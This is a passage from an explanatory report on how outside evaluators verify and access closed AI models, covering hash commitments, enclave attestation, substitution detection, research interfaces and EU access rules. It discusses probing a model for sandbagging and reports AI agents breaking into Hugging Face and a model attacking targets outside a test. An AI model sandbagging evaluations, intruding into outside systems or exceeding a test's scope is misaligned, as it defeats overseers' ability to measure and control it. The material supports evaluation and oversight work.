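Bucknall and colleagues suggest the simplest check, which is to give each version of the model its own identifier. A product name isn't enough if the developer reuses it for each new model. The identifier should also cover the system prompt, filters and sampling settings, or the loosened filter in the example would go unrecorded. Research interfaces can help by keeping old versions available for repeat tests.

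### A commitment to the file

The developer decides which file gets an identifier, so it also has to link the two, which it can do by publishing the file's hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights. Publishing the hash before the test commits the developer to that file, because anyone who is later allowed to hash the file can check whether it is the one the developer named.

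A dishonest developer could submit one model and sell another without failing the hash check if both had the same hash. With a 256-bit hash, finding any two files with the same hash takes about 2^128 attempts, or 3 × 10^38. A computer making a billion billion attempts per second would need more than 10 trillion years.

Plain hashes are less safe for short secrets. If the developer commits to a record of which of its ten filters are on, there are only 1,024 possible records, and anyone can hash them all and find the match. The developer should hash the secret m together with a long random number r, publish c = H(r, m), and reveal r and m for the check. The evaluator can commit to its questions, answer key and scoring script in the same way, which proves that it didn't change them after seeing the score.

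A commitment doesn't show which file the developer ran. It is also stricter than one might want. Companies often serve a quantised copy of a model, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and computing time. The copy may behave almost identically, but its hash will be unrelated to the original's.

### Attestation that the agreed code ran on that file

When an enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software it has loaded and signs the resulting hash, which is called a measurement. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how an outside evaluator checks that the signature traces back to the hardware vendor and that the measurement matches the expected value. The evaluator also supplies a fresh random number that the signed attestation must include, so that nobody can pass off an old one as new.

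The measurement may not cover the model's weights, since they are often too large to be part of the software and are loaded after the enclave has started. In that case, an evaluator who checks only the measurement knows which program ran but can't tell which model it used. To identify the model, the software has to hash the weights as they arrive and include the hash in a further signed statement.

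To know what the attested code does, someone has to read the source, build the software from it and check that the build's measurement matches the attested one. Outsiders couldn't fully do this in the Gemini pilot.

### A signed result

The enclave can sign the score before releasing it, so that any later change can be detected. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes what such a signed record should contain when a public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to hide the model and its scoring rules so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them, but applicants want to know that the declared model was run on their unaltered proposal.

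In Bicakci's design, each proposal gets a signed bundle containing the measurement, the attestation, a timestamp, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text given to the model and the output. The agency publishes a list of approved hashes in advance, in a log that nobody can edit without leaving evidence. Bicakci notes a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list itself, and would prefer an independent body to hold it. A developer would have the same conflict if it maintained the list for a test of its own model.

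Bicakci claims only that attestation makes part of an evaluation checkable. Attestation can prove that the approved model processed the unaltered input and that nobody changed the output, but it can't prove that the evaluation was fair or correct. The enclave will still sign the score of 143 if 20 answers in the evaluator's key are wrong or the model was sandbagging. The paper presents a design and reports no working system.

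A signature also doesn't show how many runs there were, so someone could run the test ten times and report only the best result with a valid signature. The evaluator can reduce this risk by releasing its questions only to enclaves whose start is already recorded in the public log, because an abandoned run would then appear there as a start without a result.

### The service that people use

Checking which model is running is hardest after release, because the service runs on the developer's machines and can handle some queries differently from others. The evaluator could rerun its questions on the public service, but a similar score would prove little. Suppose the service sends 5% of queries to a cheaper model that would get 80 of the 400 questions right instead of 143. The expected score would fall by only about three questions, while chance alone gives a standard deviation of almost ten.

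*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) evaluates several outside checks on open models. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of its quantised copy were right about half the time, no more accurate than guessing. Benchmark scores barely differed, at 78.2% and 77.8% on MMLU for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. A statistical test that compares samples of text failed when only 20% of the replies came from the substitute. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the right model. Log-probabilities gave a stronger signal, but the checker needs its own copy of the model for comparison.

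Karvonen and colleagues found a more precise method, which also needs a copy. Many services choose each token by adding random noise to the logits and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that determines all the random values. A checker who has the model and the seed can recompute nearly every choice, and in their experiments more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where they differ, the checker measures the gap

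d = (z(v) + T·g(v)) − (z(c) + T·g(c)),

where v is the token the checker gets, c is the token the service returned, z is the logit, g is the noise and T is the temperature. Harmless numerical differences between machines give small gaps, and a different model gives larger ones. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model from a copy quantised to 4 bits almost perfectly.

For a closed model, the developer could keep the committed file in an enclave and let the evaluator replay a random sample of the service's replies there. If 1% of replies came from another model, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. For this to work, the developer must disclose the seeds or answer at temperature zero, and the evaluator's queries must look like ordinary traffic. Karvonen and colleagues demonstrated the method on models with public weights,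 so its use on a closed service is still a proposal.

A detected difference doesn't prove that the provider cheated. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises existing tests for comparing a service with a single reference set-up, which makes an honest provider's change of settings look like a substitution. The developer therefore needs to record its changes so that the evaluator can tell a bug fix from a different model.

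### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) combines all these checks in one protocol. In an optional first step, an enclave quantises the developer's model and signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and quantised models. A fresh enclave then receives the encrypted model, test code and questions, runs the test, and publishes the score with the hashes of all the inputs. The public service also runs in an enclave. It starts only if the model's hash matches the log, and it attaches an attestation to each reply.

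The University of Cambridge researchers built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a summarisation task and ToxicChat, which tests how a model handles toxic requests. The enclave had no graphics chip and little memory, so they had to quantise the model to 4 bits.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave, model not quantised to 4 bits |
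|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to a reference (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that running in an enclave costs 2.2 times as much as running on a processor without one and 21.7 times as much as running on a graphics chip. By their prices, however, the processor without an enclave costs 21.7 times as much as the graphics chip, and the enclave costs about 48 times as much. At 1.84 tokens per second, the 800,000 tokens that our 400 questions might need would take the enclave five days, compared with 66 minutes on the graphics chip.

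The accuracy figures matter more for safety, because testing a weakened copy for hazardous knowledge could make the real model look safer than it is. The enclave can prove that the quantised model came from the original, but not that the two are equally capable. Part of the MMLU gap may come from other settings, and the text also gives 54.6% for the larger version.

Enclaves on graphics chips remove most of the overhead. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of under 3% in throughput on an NVIDIA H100 handling 64 requests at once, though the first token took 16% longer to arrive. They think the main obstacle is whether providers are willing to offer attestation. The evidence for larger models comes from *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting. It reports that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran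 GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight graphics chips in an enclave. Running the model while reading its activations was 33% to 38% slower than doing the same work outside an enclave. If others can repeat this, attested tests could go beyond queries and cover models too large for one chip.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware vendor. They prove mathematically that a committed model produced a given output, without revealing the weights. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds to prove each token, or between four hours and eight days for 800,000 tokens. Proving time grows with the size of the model, so a frontier model would probably take longer. *Sable* (2026), one of the fast systems, leaves hiding the weights to future work.

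### An auditor in a box

Some checks need judgement that a fixed script can't supply. For example, an evaluator might want to know whether a new system prompt differs from the tested one in any way that affects safety, while the developer wants to keep both prompts secret. The "auditor in a box" proposal uses an openly available language model, running in an enclave, to answer such questions. Both sides sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the code, the model's prompts and the permitted output, which can be as little as one yes or no. They then encrypt their data and send it to the enclave.

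The model in the box will sometimes be wrong. If it flags a harmless change, the developer can appeal by submitting further evidence to the box within a set period. A public record lists successful and failed appeals, so repeated attempts are easy to notice. Deliberate deception is harder to prevent, because the developer can download the same model and try different wordings until one fools it. The box therefore also needs a way to detect such manipulation.

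The answer also covers only what the developer submits. A developer could give the box one system prompt and use another in its product. To guard against this, the proposal calls for a human auditor with broad access to the company to check regularly that the box is still connected to the real systems. The designers have run example plans in a working enclave, but they describe the system as a basic prototype and are still looking for people to use it on real problems.

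### Judging a published result

A reader who sees "the model answered 143 of 400 questions" can work through these questions:

1. Which version did the evaluator test, and how did its weights, safeguards, system prompt and settings differ from the released product? If the report doesn't say, the score may describe a model that nobody can use.
2. Did the developer publish a hash before the test? Without one, nobody can later prove which file the score belongs to.
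3. Did the attestation cover the weights as well as the software, and who checked it? A check by the developer alone is only slightly better than its word.
4. Could outsiders rebuild the software and get the same measurement? Otherwise they have to trust whoever supplied the expected value.
5. Did the enclave run the full model or a quantised copy? A low score from a copy needs a comparison with the original.
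6. How many versions and runs were there, and does a public log show them all? If not, the result may be the best of several.
7. Has anyone compared the deployed service with the tested file since release, and by what method? A repeated benchmark score is weak evidence, and a replay against the committed file is much stronger.
8. What has the developer changed since the test? A change of filter can make the score for the safeguarded version out of date while the hash of the weights stays the same.

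## Building one research interface across developers

An evaluator who has tested one developer's model with the 400 questions has to start almost from scratch with the next developer, which offers different functions, sets its own limits and wants its own contract. Hurel and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that access decisions were still ad hoc, and that countries, organisations and agreements used different terms for levels of access.

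A research interface lets approved researchers run experiments on a closed model, with more functions than customers get. If several developers offered the same interface, an evaluator could write an experiment once and run it on each of their models. The results would also be easier to compare. If one model scores 143 through an interface that returns log-probabilities and another scores 120 through one that returns only text, part of the gap may come from the difference between the interfaces. Common terms would reduce negotiation too. Ten evaluators and five developers might need 50 agreements if each pair signed its own, but only 15 signatures if everyone accepted the same terms.

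### The 2023 proposal

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build such interfaces and listed five features to add to ordinary querying:

- Model information. Researchers should know exactly which model they are using, roughly how large it is, how the developer fine-tuned it and what data it trained on. Relative sizes can be enough. Someone who studies how behaviour changes with scale may only need to know that one model is four times as large as another.
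- Logits and a choice of sampling methods. Besides scoring answers, researchers need these to compute perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens it is exp(−(1/n) Σ log p), where p is the probability the model gave each token. A model that gives every token a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4.
- Version stability. Old models should stay available after new ones come out, so that others can repeat an experiment and compare generations.
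- Fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning is the minimum, and trusted researchers who can show a need should get more. The developer should also explain the training algorithm. Bucknall and Trager think this is not very sensitive, because it describes the training added on top and not the base model.
- Model families, meaning sets of models that differ in one respect, such as size or amount of fine-tuning. If a model's biology score is the same before and after a stage of training, that stage probably didn't add or remove the knowledge.

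They left out reading and altering model internals because the internals are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. One researcher they interviewed thought that interpretability work needed "full code access to the model in some complicated way" and that nobody could yet do it through an API.

A developer could build the research interface on its commercial one or run it separately. Bucknall and Trager saw a reason to separate them if strict security checks would slow the service for paying customers. They also noted that the interface wouldn't help people who study pretraining or projects that need a lot of human labour, and that the law might stop a developer from describing its training data.

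### What developers have offered

Bucknall and Trager recorded what three companies' commercial interfaces allowed on 10 August 2023:

| Function | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log-probabilities | Five most likely tokens | No | No |
| Sampling settings | Yes, including raising or lowering chosen tokens | Basic settings | Basic settings |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Base GPT-3 models only | Only by individual request | No |
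| Model families | Yes | Yes | No |
| Custom loss or reinforcement learning | No | No | No |
| Training data, snapshots, design details | No | No | No |
| Reading or altering internals | No | No | No |

Log-probabilities have become harder to get since then, because providers restricted the functions that researchers had used to work out a model's width. Fine-tuning has become more available. OpenAI extended supervised fine-tuning to its chat models, and in 2025 it began to offer reinforcement learning on one of its reasoning models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also run programmes that give researchers free credit for the ordinary interface, which makes tests cheaper but adds no functions.

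Companies have also started to vet people who need looser safeguards. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks the identity of cybersecurity researchers and lets them use more permissive models. Hurel and colleagues point out that it covers no other kind of evaluation. Anthropic has a similar Cyber Verification Program, according to the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 LessWrong forum post. Access appears to vary by company and evaluator. According to the same discussion, OpenAI let the evaluation group METR test its GPT-5.6 Sol model without safeguards before release, while Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, had no version of Anthropic's Fable model without the filters that restrict AI research.

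No leading developer has announced a research interface that lets outsiders read or alter the internals of its closed models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access to such models. In May, Hurel and colleagues knew of no shared international standard for any kind of access.

### Open models that somebody else hosts

The nearest working example is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs models with public weights for researchers. Researchers can in principle download these models, but the largest need more hardware than most university groups have. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed NDIF with a publicly funded computing cluster at the University of Illinois. NDIF gives out free access keys and hosts several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models. Researchers write their experiments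 with NNsight, a library that extends PyTorch, the most common neural network toolkit.

Take the search for sandbagging in our example. The evaluator has trained a probe on easy questions that the model got wrong on instruction, and now wants to apply it to one of the 400 questions. It also wants to suppress the pattern that the probe detects and see which answer the model then prefers. In simplified form, the request is:

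```python
# w and b describe the probe that the evaluator trained earlier
with model.trace(question, remote=True):
    a = model.layers[40].output[last_token]
    score = save(w @ a + b)
    model.layers[40].output[last_token] = a - (w @ a) / (w @ w) * w
    letters = save(model.logits[last_token, ["A", "B", "C", "D"]])
```

The sign `@` multiplies two lists of numbers item by item and adds up the products. Suppose the activations a are (3, 1), w is (1, 2) and b is −3. Then w @ a is 5 and the probe's score is 2, which is above zero, so the probe reports sandbagging. Since w @ w is also 5, the next line subtracts w from a once, leaving (2, −1). Applying `@` to w and this result gives zero, so the probe would no longer detect its pattern.

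The request then goes through four steps:

1. The library does not run these lines on the evaluator's computer. It records them as an "intervention graph", a list of operations and of the values that each one needs.
2. It sends the graph to the server with the question and the evaluator's key. The server already has the model loaded.
3. The server runs the model on the question. When the computation reaches layer 40, the server carries out the recorded operations, puts the changed activations in place of the old ones and lets the model continue.
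4. The server returns the values that the code marked with `save`, which here are the probe's score and four logits, and discards the rest.

To see the effect of the change, the evaluator sends the same request again without the line that alters the activations.

The request changes one run but does not change the model's weights, so the next user gets the original model and many people can share one loaded copy. A server can process their requests one at a time, or several together if each user's changes apply only to that user's inputs.

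*NDIF resilient ecosystem*, a paper by the project's own team, calls NNsight a structured access API because researchers' code can change how a remote model runs "without taking custody of the underlying model". A closed developer would need similar engineering, but also protection against weight theft, which NDIF doesn't need because anyone can download the models it hosts. *NNsight and NDIF* lists access to model parameters as a key feature of the library. On a closed model, a line of code that saved the parameters of layer 40 would give the researcher some of the weights the developer is protecting, so the developer would have to remove that function and limit what the others can return. NDIF is good evidence that researchers can do detailed experiments on a model remotely, but it provides little evidence about whether a developer can let them do so safely.

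### The same request on a second model

The evaluator now sends the request to another developer, whose server accepts the same code. Almost every line can go wrong:

| Part of the request | Difference in the second model | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|
| `layers[40]` | It has 32 layers | An error |
| `layers[40]` | It has 120 layers, so layer 40 is a third of the way through instead of half | A plausible but misleading score |
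| `w` | Its activations have 6,144 numbers instead of 4,096 | An error |
| `w` | Its activations have 4,096 numbers, but they mean different things | A meaningless score |
| `last_token` | Its chat format adds marker tokens after the question | A score for the wrong position |
| `["A", "B", "C", "D"]` | It writes the letters with a space in front, as different tokens | Logits for tokens it would hardly ever use |
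| `logits` | Its developer doesn't return them | An error, if the interface reports it |

The plausible wrong numbers are worse than the errors, because the evaluator sees the errors but can miss the wrong numbers and put them in a report. w has to be trained again on each model, since models trained separately don't store the same idea in the same pattern of numbers.

The way a company serves its model can also interfere with experiments. Services often store the computation for a prompt's opening and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. If an evaluator tries to alter activations in that opening, the server may use the stored computation instead, so the change has no effect. The evaluator could easily conclude that those activations don't matter.

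### What a standard would have to fix

| Subject | What the developers would need to agree on |
|---|---|
| Names of internal locations | Common names for points that most designs share, such as "after the middle layer" |
| Permitted operations | Which readings, changes and calculations every server supports, and which need special approval |
| Output limits | How many values a request may return, how precisely, and how totals add up over time |
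| Identity and permissions | Who may use which version and operation, and until when |
| Logging | What the server records, who can read it, and whether it keeps the questions or only a hash of them |
| Errors | Separate messages for "not permitted", "does not exist", "blocked by a filter" and "failed" |
| Old versions | How long the developer keeps them, and how an evaluator can get one back |

Naming locations within a model is the hardest part of a shared interface, because a layer number reveals something about the model's design. A standard could instead use relative depth, with ten fixed points. If it accepted every whole percentage, an evaluator could request the activations at each one from 1% to 100% and learn the number of layers by counting the different results, which would be 80 for an 80-layer model. With ten points, every model with at least ten layers gives ten different results,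 so this method wouldn't reveal how many layers it has.

Probes have the same problem, since an evaluator who supplies w has to know how many numbers it should contain. The server could instead train the probe itself. The evaluator would send labelled examples, choose one of the ten points and receive only the probe's classifications, so the same request would work on models of any width. The evaluator couldn't inspect w to see whether the probe had learned something irrelevant, but could check with a second set of examples that have either the irrelevant feature or the real one, but not both.

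The way an interface reports errors can affect scores. Suppose a filter blocks 60 of 400 questions, the interface returns empty replies for them, and the model gets 143 of the other 340 right. An evaluator who can't tell a blocked question from a failed one would report 36%, even though the model correctly answered 42% of the questions that reached it.

Storing old versions costs little, but running a large one ties up many chips. A developer could keep retired models on disk and load them for booked periods. Security is one reason to restrict who can book them, as Kembery and colleagues warn that people might use poorly secured older models to jailbreak newer ones.

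### Common levels and minimum conditions

Most existing proposals standardise the terms of access and leave the technical format open. Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts through consultations and three workshops in late 2025. They want developers and evaluators to agree on one set of access levels, and suggest the AL1 to AL3 scheme of Charnock and colleagues as a candidate. They also want a shared map of which kind of evaluation needs which kind of access, and common practices for granting, monitoring and revoking it. One of their security measures, "scoped" interfaces that offer only the functions an agreed test needs, would suit a common research interface. They warn that laws and standards in different countries could define adequate access differently. An evaluator who works across borders might then face contradictory requirements.

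AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for outside tests, including the background information that evaluators should receive. A developer could satisfy much of this by email, so AEF-1 would make tests more informative but would not make experiments portable between developers. A standard interface still needs similar conditions, because two developers could accept identical requests and supply model versions with different safeguards.

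Developers and regulators have been less specific. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, outlines its members' practices for outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each firm much choice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for appropriate access without specifying what that means in practice. Kembery and colleagues suggest that each company publish its criteria for extending, withdrawing or refusing access, which would at least let outsiders see where the companies differ.

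### Parity between insiders and outsiders

Another way to set the level of access is to compare evaluators with the developer's own staff. *Model access for third-parties* calls the difference a model access gap and argues that the AI safety community should prioritize closing it. It lists five possible causes, in decreasing order of expected severity: developers never release their best models, they release them late, outsiders face safeguards that employees don't, outsiders can't afford to use the models as heavily, and outsiders can't fine-tune them.

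The post focuses on using models to speed up research. It expects public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months and argues that this delay will matter more as progress accelerates. In the forecasting model it draws on, the best internal model in June 2028 makes software research 2.8 times as fast, and one three months older makes it perhaps twice as fast. By May 2029 the figures are 1,700 and 84, so the gap grows from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 20. The post says these numbers probably overstate the gap for outsiders, who mostly do other kinds of work. The forecast is also highly speculative.

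Evaluators mostly want to study models, which requires different kinds of access from using them. One reply to the post says that fine-tuning, access to internals and the ability to write the start of the model's reply are much more important for studying models than for using them. The post ranks fine-tuning last among its causes because it considers only how models are used.

Parity would give a standard the simple rule that an approved evaluator can do whatever the developer's safety staff can do through the research interface. Evaluators' access would then improve automatically as internal tools do. But deciding which employees to compare evaluators with is hard. The same reply predicts that a company may restrict its best models to an ever smaller group of its own employees, and parity with a safety team that has no access to those models would help little. Employees also work for one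 developer, while an evaluator may test a rival's models next month, so a developer can reasonably set tighter output limits for evaluators even when it offers them the same operations.

### Objections to a common interface

Secrecy about architecture is a good reason to refuse some requests, such as saving raw activations from every layer, but a weaker reason to refuse probes that run on the server and return verdicts. Those probes would still leak some information. If a model has an unusual design, for example, a "no such location" error where other models return a result would hint at that design.

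Serving systems pose a practical problem because they discard most internal values immediately after using them. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 4,096, the activations after every layer take up about 655 kilobytes per token at two bytes a number. A 2,000-token reply would produce 1.3 gigabytes of activations and 8 kilobytes of text. But few experiments need all of this. The request above reads one layer at one token, about 8 kilobytes, and reduces it to a single score. A developer could also avoid slowing the service for customers by running research requests on a separate copy of the model, as Bucknall and Trager suggest. The evaluator should then send some of the same prompts to both copies to check that they behave alike.

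The developer bears the cost and may see little benefit, which Bucknall and Trager thought could strongly discourage companies. Part of the work may already be done, since many of the interpretability papers they collected came from researchers studying their own organisation's model, but adapting such tools for outsiders still takes effort. According to the reply that separated studying models from using them, companies will want to depend less on trusting their own employees, and will therefore need fine-tuning services that are safe even if a user is hostile. If that prediction is right, opening these services to a few evaluators would be easier than it is now. But a company could just as well reduce its dependence on trust by cutting off access for most of its staff.

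A common interface could also give attackers a common target. If five developers ran the same server software, one flaw would expose all five models, and so would one stolen login if it worked everywhere. The developers can avoid most of this risk by sharing a request format while each writes its own server software and issues its own logins, which expire automatically. Bucknall and Trager also consider an independent organisation between developers and researchers. It could apply the same rules to everyone, but it would become a common target itself if it held the logins. They caution that such a body could break competition law, make it harder for newcomers to enter the field or strengthen the leading companies.

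The best-supported objection is that a fixed menu of operations lags behind research. Bucknall and Trager's list, for example, omits letting researchers write the beginning of a model's reply, which later became one of the most successful ways of getting models to reveal what they were hiding. A list from 2026 will probably have similar gaps by 2029. NNsight avoids the problem by supporting basic operations that researchers can combine as they like, but that freedom makes it risky on a closed model. A standard could instead cover a small set of operations that all developers support, and leave everything else to the slower route of submitting code for approval. When evaluators keep sending nearly the same script to several developers, the developers can add it to the common set.

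## Agreeing on information, time, publication and withdrawal

An evaluator can have all the access to a model that it asked for and still produce a result of little use. It may know nothing about the model's training, have only three days, or need the developer's permission to publish. The developer may also stop the test halfway. Charnock and colleagues treat depth of access, the information the developer shares and the time it allows as three things to settle. The developer and evaluator also need to agree on publication, payment, legal protection and the right to stop a test.

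### What the developer tells the evaluator

Charnock and colleagues sort non-public information into four kinds and describe three levels of disclosure for each:

| Kind | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources left out, hazardous topics left in, subjects of the safety training | Share of hazardous material, and how much got past the filters | Full breakdown, methods of selecting data, controlled searches of the dataset |
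| Deployment | System prompt, and the tools and permissions the model will have | Tool configurations, sampling settings | Design of the software that turns the model into an agent |
| Internal tests | Bare assertions about the results | Methods, sample sizes, confidence intervals | Full reports with thresholds, transcripts of attempts to break the safeguards |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards and known weaknesses | Design and error rates of the filters | Direct access to the filters, safety training data, rules for employees |

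Each kind of information could help explain a score of 143 on the 400 biology questions. If the developer removed virology papers from the training data, the model may lack the knowledge to answer correctly. If the system prompt instructs the model to avoid discussing pathogens, it may be able to answer more questions correctly than it did.

A developer can disclose as little as one sentence about its internal tests. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own results. Such an assurance reveals almost nothing, but the evaluator can't check it or learn how hard the developer's testers tried.

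The evaluator also needs to know which score would change the developer's decision, but Charnock and colleagues list thresholds only under comprehensive disclosure. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights, it asked for clear criteria for rating a model "High" in capability, a category in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. Without a threshold, the developer could make the same decision whether the score was 143 or 300.

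### How long, and when

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have one to three weeks can usually find only obvious problems, using tools they already have. They lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer tests tie up the developer's staff and may delay the release, and the model may change so much during testing that the results apply to an old version.

The evaluator in our example could spend the first three of its 20 business days getting its script working on the developer's server, and the next two running the questions with and without safeguards. It could then spend five days reading the failures and improving the prompts, five fine-tuning a copy and testing it, three repeating runs, and two writing. With only five days, it would have to stop at its first score, without knowing whether better prompts or fine-tuning would have raised it.

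More information helps evaluators only if they have time to read it. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Access to log-probabilities can save some time, but Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can fully replace another.

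The timing of a test matters as well as its length. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Four weeks of testing just before launch would come too late for a model that had already caused harm inside the company. Testing earlier versions helps, but their scores may not apply to the released model. In a Future of Life Institute survey of AI companies (2025), OpenAI said that testers of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. An evaluator with both can find problems early and then check whether they persist.

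### The access provisions of the EU code

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

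Charnock and colleagues describe the Code's standard as "appropriate" access. In the original text, which stands in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise "adequate" access and use "appropriate" to qualify the details. Under Appendix 3.4, teams that test a model should receive:

- access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, logits and chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards;
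- the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier test results, as appropriate for the risk and the method;
- time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, with at least 20 business days as an example that suits most risks and methods;
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help, including help to find bugs or refusals that would make the model look weaker than it is.

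Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent outside evaluators. The 20 business days include time for designing the test, so a developer could argue that some may pass before the evaluator gets the model. An agreement should start the 20 days at the evaluator's first successful query.

Signatories can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed the full process. Its scores on simple benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from negligible differences, and there must be no known change that would materially raise the risk. The second is when a signatory searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then take the missing test into account when it judges the risk. Evaluators qualify only if they have expertise in the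 risk, adequate security and an agreement to protect confidential information. Those who could reach the weights of an unreleased model are also subject to background checks.

Under the Code, the developer may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission before release. After release, it may store and analyse them without permission as part of monitoring to assess and reduce risk, but it still can't train on them without permission. An evaluator who wants to reuse the 400 questions should therefore ask for the stricter rule to continue after release.

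### Whether the access levels match the Code

Charnock and colleagues believe that their access levels correspond to three standards in the Code. They match AL1 to "best practice", meaning the techniques developers generally accept as best, AL2 to "the state of the art", and AL3 to "more innovative" methods that go beyond it. This is a reasonable description of what companies had done by January 2026, but a less convincing account of what the Code requires.

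AL3 includes gradients and full access to activations and logits, and Appendix 3.4 already lists all three as things an evaluation team may need. The words "as appropriate" leave a developer room to refuse them, but not on the grounds that they go beyond the Code.

AL1, by contrast, will often provide too little access when the Code requires an outside evaluator. The Code's opening principles state that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Under Appendix 3.2, signatories are to use state-of-the-art methods of drawing out a model's abilities, such as fine-tuning, and to match what people who might misuse the model could do. AL1 includes no fine-tuning. Many of the minor updates and low-risk models it is meant for would count as similarly safe and so need no outside test. Charnock and colleagues themselves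 caution that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply.

The levels also don't reliably indicate how much information is provided. AL1 supposedly provides minimal information but includes the design and error rates of the safety filters, which the same paper classes as substantial. AL2 supposedly provides substantial information but adds nothing about training data, because no company seemed to have disclosed more. Both levels allow at least 20 business days, so time doesn't distinguish them either. An agreement that lists the items to be provided will cause fewer disputes than one that names a level.

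### What evaluators have received

Charnock and colleagues say in one place that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in another that they had one week. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists what the company gave METR and other testers for GPT-5. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the institute's work on a later OpenAI model. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports on a test of the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents, carried out by METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

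In September 2026, OpenAI promised to let outsiders assess its models during training. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had named no partner and set no access terms. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements.

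| What evaluators tested | What they received | Time | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (METR and others, 2025) | Early checkpoints and some internal results; for some testers, versions with fewer safeguards or the chain of thought | Before release | Reports that OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss (METR, 2025) | Test transcripts and details of the fine-tuning, for a review of OpenAI's methods | Several weeks | METR's review, including the questions OpenAI left open |
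| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) | Access before release | A week or less | Findings in Anthropic's system card |
| OpenAI's monitoring system (METR, Redwood Research, 2026) | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, on OpenAI's devices and premises | 21 July to 11 August, or 16 business days | A broad summary |
| GPT-6 Astra (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) | The model with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off | Before release | How often it attacked targets outside the test |
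| OpenAI models in training and internal use (Apollo Research, agreed November 2026) | Selected checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports |

Most of these cases involve OpenAI, so they are weak evidence about the industry as a whole, but they suggest that OpenAI's terms have become more generous. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research allows about four times that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another of the four, a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

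The interpretability company Goodfire will also analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, according to an announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If it does, part of AL3 will be in use within about a year of the paper that called it experimental. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the arrangement is closer to contract work than to an outside test.

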